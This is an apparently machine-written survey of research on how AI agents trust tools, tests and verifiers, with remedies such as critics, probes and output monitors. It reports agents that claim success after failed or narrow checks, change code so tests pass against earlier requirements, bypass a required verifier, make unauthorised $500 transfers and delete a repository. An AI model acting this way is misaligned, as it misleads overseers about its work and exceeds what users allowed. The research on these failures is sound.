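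Seven models attempted 1,000 problems with and without a code interpreter. Their average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with code, but the written solutions got somewhat worse among those with correct final answers. Solutions written with code left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% without code. A model trained to grade individual steps gave them an average score of 71.1, down from 76.7. When GPT-5 compared pairs of solutions for errors in reasoning, it preferred the one written without code 52.4% of the time.

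Individual models varied a good deal around these averages. GPT-4.1 Mini had the largest loss, and its solutions without code won 58.6% of the comparisons. But o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained the most accuracy from code (19.3 and 12.5 points), and GPT-5 preferred their solutions with code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning was generally worse in solutions with more tool calls. Harder problems probably require more calls, so this does not show that the extra calls caused the decline.

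## Tests and verifiers that check the agent's own work

Test suites, compilers and proof checkers evaluate an answer that the agent has already produced, whereas a calculator or search engine supplies part of the answer. The agent also has a lot of control over this evaluation, because it often writes the test, chooses when to run it and decides what the output means.

A test can therefore work correctly and still mislead the agent. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts names while ignoring capitalization, and the agent overlooks the part about capitalization. It writes the function and tests it on three lower-case names, and the test passes. The function does sort those names correctly, but the test could not have exposed the mistake because it was based on the same misreading as the code.

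### From draft to submission

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. In one example, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n for the proof checker Coq. The agent filled in the two missing steps and ran Coq, which rejected one step because the two sides of an equation did not match. The agent read the message, worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, and rewrote the step. Coq accepted the new version, and the agent submitted it.

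The check worked well because the user wanted a proof that Coq would accept, and Coq tested exactly that. Most tasks have no check that covers everything the user asked for, so a check can be too narrow to expose a mistake. Even when a check exposes one, the agent may not act on it, and may claim more in its final report than the check showed.

### How often a check exposes a wrong draft

Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. Three language models read each transcript, found the point at which the agent first had a complete draft, and classified the outcome of the agent's first round of checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official tests on the draft. This gave four main outcomes.

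| | Check exposes an error | Check exposes no error |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | Detected error | Missed error |
| Draft is correct | False alarm | Correct pass |

The agents checked 99.5% of their drafts, although their basic instructions did not tell them to, and fewer than 1% of the checks gave no usable result. When a check reported an error, the draft was wrong 92.7% of the time, but the checks reported errors in only 61.4% of the wrong drafts. When a check reported no error, the draft was correct just 51.5% of the time.

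How much a pass is worth depends on how good the drafts are to begin with. Let a be the share of drafts that are correct, c the share of correct drafts that pass, and d the share of wrong drafts in which the check exposes an error. Leaving aside checks with no usable result, the chance that a passing draft is correct is

ac / [ac + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

The table shows some of the ten models.

| Model | Correct first drafts | Wrong drafts exposed | Passing drafts that were correct | Exposed errors repaired | Correct at the end |
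|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

The smallest Qwen model's checks caught more of its wrong drafts than GPT-5.5's did, presumably because its mistakes were more obvious. But so few of its drafts were correct that about 70% of those that passed its checks were still wrong.

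These rates describe only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points between its first drafts and its final solutions. Fixing errors exposed in the first round accounts for about 19 of those points (50.8% × 49.6% × 75.5%), so the model evidently fixed other errors later. The classifications also contain some mistakes. On 20 human-reviewed transcripts, the three judges were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time.

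### Passes that cover too little

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody corrects a coding agent's mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never saw the results. Each of the ten models they tested completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of a model's chains ended with code that passed every test.

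The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of the failed submissions followed a passing run. This is strong evidence of misplaced trust in a verifier, because the agents relied on passes that barely distinguished good code from bad when they submitted their work. It does not mean that testing was useless, since earlier test failures had probably already led the agents to fix many mistakes, leaving the ones that their tests could not catch.

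The agents had not always written the tests that misled them. Cuadron and Gupta also examined 300 failed submissions from earlier runs of five models. In 184 of these, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of those, the last run used the project's existing test suite, which may not test the new request at all.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function. Two of them had to create a command even when used alone, and they did. The next request, which began a new conversation, was to make the decorators work when stacked on the same function. The agent looked for older behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and decided there was none. It redesigned them, tested the stacked form, saw all 41 application tests pass and submitted. The two decorators no longer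 worked alone, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain. The request had not mentioned using them alone, but half of all graded attempts at this request, across models, preserved that behaviour.

Mistakes like this also make later work harder. In five models, the next request failed 22% to 30% of the time after an unnoticed mistake, compared with 4% to 17% after work that had passed the hidden tests. Part of that gap arises because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models repeat the same requests starting from the developers' own correct code. Failure rates fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, although the smallest drop could be due to chance. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

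### Failures that the agent leaves in place

An agent can also disregard a verifier by submitting its work after seeing a test fail. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions (14%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

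The count does not show why the agents went ahead. Some may have tried to fix the problem and given up, while others may have dismissed the failure as an old one unrelated to the request. Dismissing a failure can be the right choice, as it would have been when Claude Fable 5 had to add a method for lists to a project called lkml. Two of the project's tests were failing because they expected a colon that earlier requests had ruled out. The agent confirmed that the failures were older than its work and outside the request, but it added the colon anyway so that every test would pass. All 87 tests then passed, but the code no longer met the earlier requests.

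Luo and colleagues' repair rate is harder to interpret as a measure of how often agents disregard their checks. On average, agents ended with a correct solution after only 49.4% of the errors that their checks exposed. The remaining errors include some that agents tried and failed to repair. They also include some that agents never noticed, because the judges counted any output that visibly contradicted the task.

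Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents stop when they should. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change makes it wrong to proceed in the other. Sometimes the agent can discover the change only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures to stop on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool result. That figure covers all kinds of tools, not only verifiers, but some individual cases involved a verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a verifier that the task required. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verifier was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500.

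Checks can also give conflicting results. In one task, the user wanted a briefing on a legal document and asked the agent to confirm, from both the file and a registry, that the 2024 version was the approved one. The file's metadata showed 2024, but the registry showed 2025. Some models stopped and explained the problem, and others just didn't write the briefing. Others wrote it as though nothing were wrong, or wrote it and then claimed to have refused. Tasks with conflicting evidence were the hardest of the eight kinds in the benchmark, and on average the models handled both versions of a task correctly in only 28% of pairs.

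### Reports that go beyond the check

Coding agents' claims of success are poor evidence of whether their code is right. In Cuadron and Gupta's samples, agents claimed success in 79% of the submissions that failed the hidden tests and in 70% of those that passed. After breaking the decorators, GPT-5.6 wrote, "Implementation and validation are complete." It would have been more accurate to report that it had validated only the stacked form and the behaviour that the visible tests covered.

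The result of a check can also be correct only briefly. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, had agents repair faults in running business software. To test their grading system, they altered one task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once per second. The agent could not reach that process, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test write to the database had succeeded just before the fault returned. In the other six, it reported that the fault remained.

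The agents that reported success had seen the repair work and trusted that it would last. They had not ignored a failed check. Repeating the test within the same second would not have helped, but testing again after ten seconds probably would have. On the unaltered task, all 17 runs repaired the fault and reported it correctly.

Fu and colleagues present the stress test as evidence about their grading system, not the agents. They used a single agent configuration on a task designed to make repair impossible, and the reporting tool required a statement of whether the fault was resolved. The test shows how a brief success can lead to a false report, but the rate of 11 in 17 is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

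Their main experiment, which covered 3,000 runs by ten models on 20 tasks, suggests that agents often declare success too early in more ordinary conditions. On the tasks with several faults, agents applied only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They declared the job complete in 549 of these, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In 756 of the roughly 1,900 failures across the whole experiment, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. In 782 failures, the repair worked at first but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. A run could have both problems. These totals do not separate agents that misread a check from agents that never ran the right one.

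Spending longer on a repair did not reliably help. Among runs that applied the full repair, 72% passed when the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, compared with 19% when it took ten minutes or more. Runs that were going badly may have taken longer, but some agents also damaged a working repair by continuing to change settings. To confirm that a repair lasts, an agent has to wait and test again without changing the system in the meantime.

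### Naming the failing test

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how agents respond to external feedback on their code. After a failed submission, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the code. In one variant, the message also named the failing hidden tests without showing their contents. In another, the researchers repeated the original message after each failed repair. The table shows the share of mistakes that the agents repaired.

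| Model | Bare message once | Tests named once | Bare message repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight rounds |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four rounds |

When the agent continued in the same conversation, naming the failed tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of only telling it that something was wrong. In a new conversation, even four rounds of that bare message achieved much less than naming the tests. Cuadron and Gupta explain that the bare message doesn't change the agent's belief about what it built, while a test's name gives it a fact. A name such as "test_argument_decorator" also shows the agent where to look. But agents given the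 names in a new conversation broke working behaviour more often, in 12% to 13% of repair rounds compared with 5% to 7% after the bare message.

Agents followed the outside verdict even when it was false. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions. GPT-5.6 resubmitted the same code after only 1.4% of 2,143 false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra did so after 0.7% of 2,295. In nearly all the other cases, they changed working code, though the revised code still passed about 97% of the time. When the researchers rejected half of the correct submissions, the highest rate they tested, about a third of the agents' model calls went to needless repairs.

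This trust was misplaced, but the agents had little reason to know that, because the message told them to fix the code and nothing in it suggested that the verdict was wrong. An earlier run showed that GPT-5.6 could reject the verdict when it had evidence against it. The researchers had accidentally left files listing the false alarms where the agent could read them, and it opened at least one in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted unchanged code after 11.3% of false alarms in that run overall, but after only 1.2% in attempts where it had not read the files.

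### Separate reviewers

When an agent's tests share its misunderstandings, a review by a second model may not catch the errors they miss. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of their ten models to judge finished code, half of it correct and half wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, so an agent that treated such a review as proof would be trusting it too much. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

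Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that a separate critic improved results. They compared 17 ways of organising checks for seven coding models. The table shows the range of average accuracy gains, in percentage points, on subsets of Terminal-Bench and of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
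|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to verify the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders while the agent works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent checks again before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a new conversation and could run its own checks but not edit the work. It sent its findings to the agent, which then revised the code. The best self-checking design did almost as well as the critic on SWE-bench Verified, but the critic was cheaper. On Terminal-Bench, the critic raised costs by 13% to 25%, while designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised them by 60% to 76%.

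A critic may be useful even if its judgments of code are unreliable. If it objects to correct code and the agent's changes leave the code working, as they did after nearly all the false alarms, the agent loses only time. The real faults the critic finds are then a net gain. The critic also gives the agent specific findings, which may help in the same way as naming a failing test. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

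The critics' independence from the agent's view of the task does not fully explain the gains either. On Terminal-Bench, critics that read the whole record of the agent's work produced larger gains than critics that saw only its changes, even though the record could have exposed them to the agent's misunderstandings. On SWE-bench Verified, neither approach was consistently better.

An agent can also do damage while checking its own work. Zhang and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent was also instructed to verify its work. MiniMax M2.5, which had previously checked only its output files and their row counts, caught an error in the direction of the links in its data and passed the task. Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed the script that published the site, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

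## Ways to make reliance match reliability

Accepting wrong tool results and ignoring correct ones are faults that need opposite corrections, so a remedy for one can easily cause the other. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring both how often the agent still accepts wrong results and how often it still uses correct ones.

Suppose a search tool returns 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The agent uses all the correct answers, accepts four of the wrong ones and corrects the fifth from memory, so 96 of its answers are right. Its developer then tells it to be more sceptical. It now accepts only one of the wrong answers and corrects the other four, but it also rejects 19 of the correct ones and answers 10 of those questions wrongly from memory. It accepts 20% of wrong results instead of 80%, but only 89 of its answers are right.

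Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the result is wrong, and l the loss in accuracy when it is correct. The remedy helps overall only if the share of wrong results is greater than

l / (g + l)

In the example, g is 60 percentage points and l is about 10.5, so the instruction would help only if more than 15% of the tool's results were wrong.

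*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that when a monitor made GPT-4o-mini abstain on 33.5% of tasks, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have lowered that share to about 37%. On three open-weight models, the monitor's abstentions were no more accurate than random ones. Research on people who use AI advice has led to a similar standard. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a good intervention helps people recognise when a system is reliable, rather than just raising or lowering their average trust.

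### Instructions and labels

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when a result looks wrong. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The "compare" instruction was to check the main claim against the agent's own knowledge and the task's requirements. The "verify" instruction was to follow up a conflicting result with a substantially different check. The "disclose" instruction was to state the competing claims in the answer and explain which one the agent used. The table shows the average level without an instruction and the change in percentage points with each one.

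| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Accuracy with correct results | 94.2% | −3.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Search | Adoption of false results | 75.4% | −5.3 | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy with correct results | 68.1% | −4.5 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Sub-agent | Adoption of false results | 39.0% | −9.8 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Code | Accuracy with correct results | 99.8% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
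| Code | Adoption of false results | 40.2% | −9.0 | −9.8 | −1.6 |

The changes compare the same questions with and without the instruction, because an instruction can alter which false results an agent receives. GPT-5.4 Mini's overall adoption rate in search fell by 16 points under Compare, but by only 3 points on the questions where it received the false answer in both conditions.

Compare reduced adoption for all three tools, but it lowered accuracy with search and sub-agents. Even if every false search answer it prevented had become a correct one, it would have improved overall accuracy only if more than 38% of search results were false. Almost all of the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with false results, the false answer reached Qwen only 49% of the time under Compare, down from 90%. Qwen had probably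 begun to answer from memory without searching, which avoids false results but also misses correct ones.

Verify had the better balance, and it might do even better in ordinary use. In this test, the researchers corrupted later results in the same way as the first, so a second check had little chance of finding the correct result. Agents also have to carry out the check. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents solving mathematics problems could choose to call a formal verifier. In two set-ups, they called it in only 7 of 54 and 19 of 55 trials with a corrupted result, although they answered correctly in 25 of the 26 trials where they called it.

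Instructions can't give an agent knowledge it lacks. When a sub-agent misreported papers published after the models' training, adoption was 58.2% without an instruction, 54.1% with Compare and 58.3% with Verify. For nineteenth-century novels, Compare lowered adoption from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%. The best instruction also differed between models. On code, Verify reduced adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4 Nano and 7 for Mini, while Compare reduced it by 7 points for Nano and 25 for Mini.

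The Disclose instruction was the least effective at stopping agents from adopting false results, but adoption is a poor measure of it because an agent that repeats a false claim and clearly warns the user about it has followed the instruction.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, which told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to make up a value. It lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs with a faulty tool and hardly affected correct answers. Most of the improvement came when the tool returned an explicit error, such as denied permission. The instruction did not help when the tool returned partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that does not detect the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

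Advice on how to recover from tool failures can also lower an agent's success rate. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in a copy of the software platform GitLab while some of their tools failed. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, advice lowered the success rate by 8.3 points, left it unchanged and raised it by 1.1 points, although missing outcomes made the last two results inconclusive. On related tasks, 161 of 192 runs ended correctly with a revised version of the advice, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral reminder. Comparing the advice with no message could not have separated its effect from that of a prompt to try again.

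#### Labels on search results

A tool's provider could label its results so that the agent knows how far to trust them. Yang and colleagues attached a source or a reliability rating to the false search results and told the agents to consider it. A "low" reliability label reduced adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label or instruction, and a "high" label had no clear effect. Numerical ratings had less effect than verbal ones, with a rating of 0.10 out of 1 reducing adoption by 2.5 points. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant average effect.

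Labels naming Wikipedia and Reuters also lowered adoption, by just under 2 points. If agents had treated the labels as evidence of quality, these should have raised adoption, so some of the reduction may come from the instruction itself. The researchers also labelled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show how labels affect adoption of correct ones. A "low" label might make agents reject correct results just as often. Even with the "low" label, the models adopted about 70% of the false answers they received. In practice, a provider would also first have to know which results deserved the label.

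### Training on good and bad results

Training might teach an agent a more general habit than an instruction can. Yang and colleagues applied four recipes to three open-weight models, using search results that were sometimes false:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The first version used 194 successful runs with correct results.
- The second version added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a false result.
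- Preference training (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) shows the model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Each of the 327 pairs preferred resisting a false result to adopting it.
- Reinforcement learning had the model try each question four times and strengthened the attempts that scored better than the others. The researchers used a method called GRPO and rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were correct or false.

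The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with resistance | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Accuracy with correct results | 92.8% | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Adoption of false results | 83.1% | −1.2 | −4.5 | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Accuracy with correct results | 94.5% | −11.0 | −8.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
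| GPT-OSS 20B | Adoption of false results | 68.8% | +12.1 | +9.7 | −1.4 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Accuracy with correct results | 95.5% | −7.2 | −3.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Adoption of false results | 67.2% | −6.1 | +4.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

Preference training was the only recipe that lowered adoption in all three models, but the reduction was clearly distinguishable from chance only for Qwen. Imitation made GPT-OSS worse on both measures. Qwen had produced all the examples, and learning to copy its style may have disrupted how GPT-OSS used search.

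These experiments used at most a few hundred examples or questions and trained only a small set of added weights, so they are weak evidence about what a developer could achieve with far more data. They do suggest that a handful of examples will not fix the problem, even when the examples show exactly the behaviour the developer wants.

Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's word-by-word probabilities, here on answers the student had written. Gemma 4 12B gave the planted false answer in about 284 of 418 runs before training, and in about 74 after training on a mixture in which 80% of the search results were false. That drop is misleading on its own, because the trained model received the false answer in only 91 runs, down from 359, and adopted it in a slightly larger share of those runs. Its accuracy with correct results also fell,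 from 93.1% to 58.6%.

### Reading and steering the model's activity

If a model's internal activity already indicates that something is wrong, changing that activity might make the model act on the information. Yang and colleagues' linear probes, which are classifiers trained on this activity, could tell false code results from correct ones almost perfectly. The researchers then tried activation steering, which uses the difference in activity between the two cases to influence the models' behaviour.

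They first averaged the difference between a model's activity after false tool results and after correct ones, using 200 arithmetic problems. This gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They then had the model work on 100 new problems and, from the first tool result onwards, added a multiple of that direction to its activity at three layers. At a strength of 1, the amount added equalled the average gap in activity between false and correct results along that direction. The table's figures are percentages of the 100 problems.

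| Model | Strength | Correct results: right answers | False results: adopted | False results: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 |
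| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 |

Light steering helped Qwen on both measures. At full strength, Qwen adopted almost no false results, but it could no longer answer most problems even when the tool worked. GPT-OSS adopted fewer false results at full strength largely because it failed to finish, with the share of runs without a usable answer rising from 23% to 41%. It gave no more right answers than before.

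Steering Gemma the opposite way, at half strength, raised its right answers with false results from 17% to 36% but barely changed adoption, so the direction evidently doesn't simply control distrust. A probe can succeed by detecting any regular difference between the two kinds of result, including one that doesn't affect what the model writes next. The researchers also steered at different layers from the ones the probes had read.

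A developer could use a probe to trigger an independent check without altering the model's activity. Yang and colleagues did not test this. The probes were trained only on arithmetic results that the models accepted, with one kind of distortion, so they might not detect a false search result or a sub-agent's mistake.

### Deciding by confidence in the code

The remedies so far mainly try to make agents more sceptical. Xu and colleagues wanted to stop mathematics models from ignoring correct results from their own code, without making them accept the output of bad programs. Their method, adaptive tool trust calibration, uses the model's confidence while it writes the program as a sign of whether to trust the output.

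The method pauses the model when it finishes a program and requests the output. A program is a series of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. At each token, the method records the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate. The confidence score C for a program of n tokens is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

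If the score C is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that expresses great confidence in the code and concludes that the model should believe the result. If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the approach. The model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself. On the problem where a model had answered 18 even though its program returned 17, C was 0.974, so the method inserted the sentence expressing confidence, and the model accepted 17.

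A doubtful token lowers the geometric mean, but less so in a long program. Ten tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give a score of about 0.93, which is below the threshold. With a hundred tokens at 0.99 and the same doubtful one, the score is about 0.98, so the model is told to trust the result, even though that one token could be the wrong sign in a formula.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It needed no training and raised average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The four models with published efficiency figures also used 5% to 11% fewer tokens. ReTool-32B improved the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%, but this gain depended heavily on two small competition sets, where accuracy rose by about 13 points. Its average gain on the other three sets was 3.8 points. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 all worked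 well, so the method did not need a finely tuned one.

These figures combine the two kinds of mistake, so they show that the balance improved but not how often the models still accepted wrong output. The score also can't detect a fault in the tool itself, because the method calculates it without using the output. If a model writes a simple multiplication with complete confidence and the interpreter returns a corrupted number, the inserted sentence will tell the model to trust that number. The method doesn't apply to search, where the model writes only the query and its confidence in the query reveals little about the pages that come back. It also requires access to token probabilities and the ability to insert text into the reasoning, which usually limits outside developers to open-weight models.

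### Monitors that know what a tool normally returns

Software outside the agent can inspect a tool's results before the agent uses them. Kraishan recommends checking what tools return as well as counting their errors, because faults that agents miss don't appear in an operator's error statistics either.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built such a check from records of tools working normally. Their program finds properties that held in every recorded result and turns them into rules, for example that a price is positive or that a reply repeats the order number from the request. Other rules cover missing fields, unfamiliar categories, dates in the wrong order and pairs of numbers with a fixed relationship. From 400 normal runs, it compiled about 15,000 rules in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

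When a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a note from the monitor that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent may ignore the note. In 80 difficult workflows with a hidden fault, the monitor raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. It turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures.

The measurable part of this gain came from the list of other tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and left the warning, completion stayed at the level without a monitor, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. So telling an agent that a result is suspect may help little if the agent doesn't know another way to get the information. Kraishan similarly found only a modest association between noticing a fault and recovering from it. Coding agents repaired more of their mistakes when they learned which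 tests had failed.

#### How often the alarm goes off

Most real tool results are presumably fine, so a monitor must rarely flag normal ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of them. Some of these were real faults, such as error pages returned as successful responses, but they did not check every flag. The monitor flagged 1.39% of simulated results with no fault.

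When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the false alarm rate is low. In the main audit, the monitor caught 79.6% of hidden faults. If 1% of results were faulty, it would correctly flag about 0.80% of all results and wrongly flag about 1.38%, so only 37% of its alarms would be real.

False alarms did not reduce overall success in the tests. On workflows without a fault, agents completed 74 of 114 runs both with and without the monitor, which rescued five runs and spoiled five others. With so few runs, the true effect could be a loss or gain of about 5 percentage points. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculated that with the largest loss in that range and the smallest plausible gain on faulty runs, the monitor would help overall only if at least 32% of runs contained a fault.

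The monitor misses faults that break none of its rules. To test it on faults it had not been designed for, the researchers copied eight types from a published account of failures in a working system. The monitor caught about 46% of these faults. Among those that Panthi and Abdelfattah classified by form, it caught 25 of 30 involving structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. Completion did not improve on this set. The monitor would probably miss a search result naming the wrong chancellor, because the name would be in the right field and format.

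### A second model that supervises the run

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor uses a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the agent. Once a tool has produced an error, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent up to five corrections, such as telling it to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

The monitor then runs a series of checks on the final answer, mostly with ordinary code. The code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the tools returned, and rejects the answer if its main figures appear in no tool output. If the answer contains no figure to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it. Only the last check uses a language model, which judges whether the agent answered the question it was asked. After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once.

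In runs with a faulty tool, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Its reliance on code was deliberate. An earlier version asked the supervising model whether the answer was fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

The monitor requires a lot of extra computation, averaging 6.4 supervisory calls in runs where the agent takes about 11 steps. It also rejected some correct answers because its code misidentified the total the task required. The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some of the benefit to the weaker agents may come from having a stronger model advise them, since the comparison was with no supervision.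 These figures come only from runs with a fault, so they do not measure the monitor's effect on an agent whose tools all work.

Partial data remained the hardest fault to handle. Fabrication in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because it responds only to errors and the tool had reported none. The checks on the final answer could not help much either, because a total correctly calculated from half the rows still matches what the tool returned.

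Comparing an agent's statements with tool output is a good way to catch misreports, such as an agent saying that a tool returned 491 when it returned 492. But because this check assumes the output is correct, it would pass a false search answer that the agent had copied faithfully. It could also reject an agent's answer when the agent had rightly replaced a broken calculator's 12 with 560,000.

### Letting an agent try its tools first

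An agent might rely on a tool more sensibly if it had already seen how the tool behaves. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let a model experiment with a set of tools in an isolated copy of the environment before giving it any tasks. The model chose what to try in 80 practice sessions, and the system stored each call with the tool's response. At each step of a later task, the agent saw up to three short excerpts from these responses.

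The excerpts show details that a tool's description may leave out. In the researchers' illustration, an agent tries to read a file by name, but the reading tool requires a code that another tool returns when it opens the file. An agent that has seen a successful example can open the file for its own task first, then read it with the new code.

With the excerpts, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 41.75% to 49.75% on 800 tasks that required several rounds of tool calls, and it used about 9% more tokens, counting the practice. Among the 797 tasks the researchers could compare in detail, 121 went from failure to success and 58 went from success to failure. Three later pairs of runs gave an average gain of 6.3 points. The content of the responses mattered, because excerpts that showed only the calls produced no detectable improvement.

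The excerpts may help less as models learn the tools. Mao and colleagues trained four smaller models on successful runs that had used the excerpts. All four then did better without excerpts than models trained on ordinary runs. For three of them, adding excerpts lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

This practice reduces mistakes in calling a tool, a major reason tool-based answers fail, but it does not show whether a particular result is true. The system withholds the errors it recorded during practice, so the excerpts the agent sees contain only responses that look successful. Practice could in principle measure reliability too, if the agent asked each tool questions with known answers and recorded how often the tool was right. Mao and colleagues did not try this, and the record would become outdated whenever the tool changed.

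## What tool use can and cannot tell an overseer

Anyone who has to approve an agent's work, or check that a remedy has improved it, usually starts from a transcript. Even if the transcript shows that the agent said a tool was reliable, called it and received a result, the agent's answer may not rest on that result.

### From a log to a conclusion

Each kind of evidence supports a different part of that reasoning.

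| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it trusts the tool | Its stated trust | Whether it follows the tool |
| A log of the call | The agent asked for a result | Whether it needed one |
| A log of the return | The result was in the context | Whether the answer depends on it |
| An answer that matches the return | The two agree | Whether the agent would have given that answer anyway |
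| The agent's explanation | How the agent describes its answer | Whether the description is accurate or complete |
| A changed answer after a changed return, with a control | The answer depended on the return | Whether it should have |

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) describes the gap in the middle of the table: "No trace states what a step relied on." Zhao's example is a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price goes out of date before the confirmation, the run fails, yet the log shows every step in the right order.

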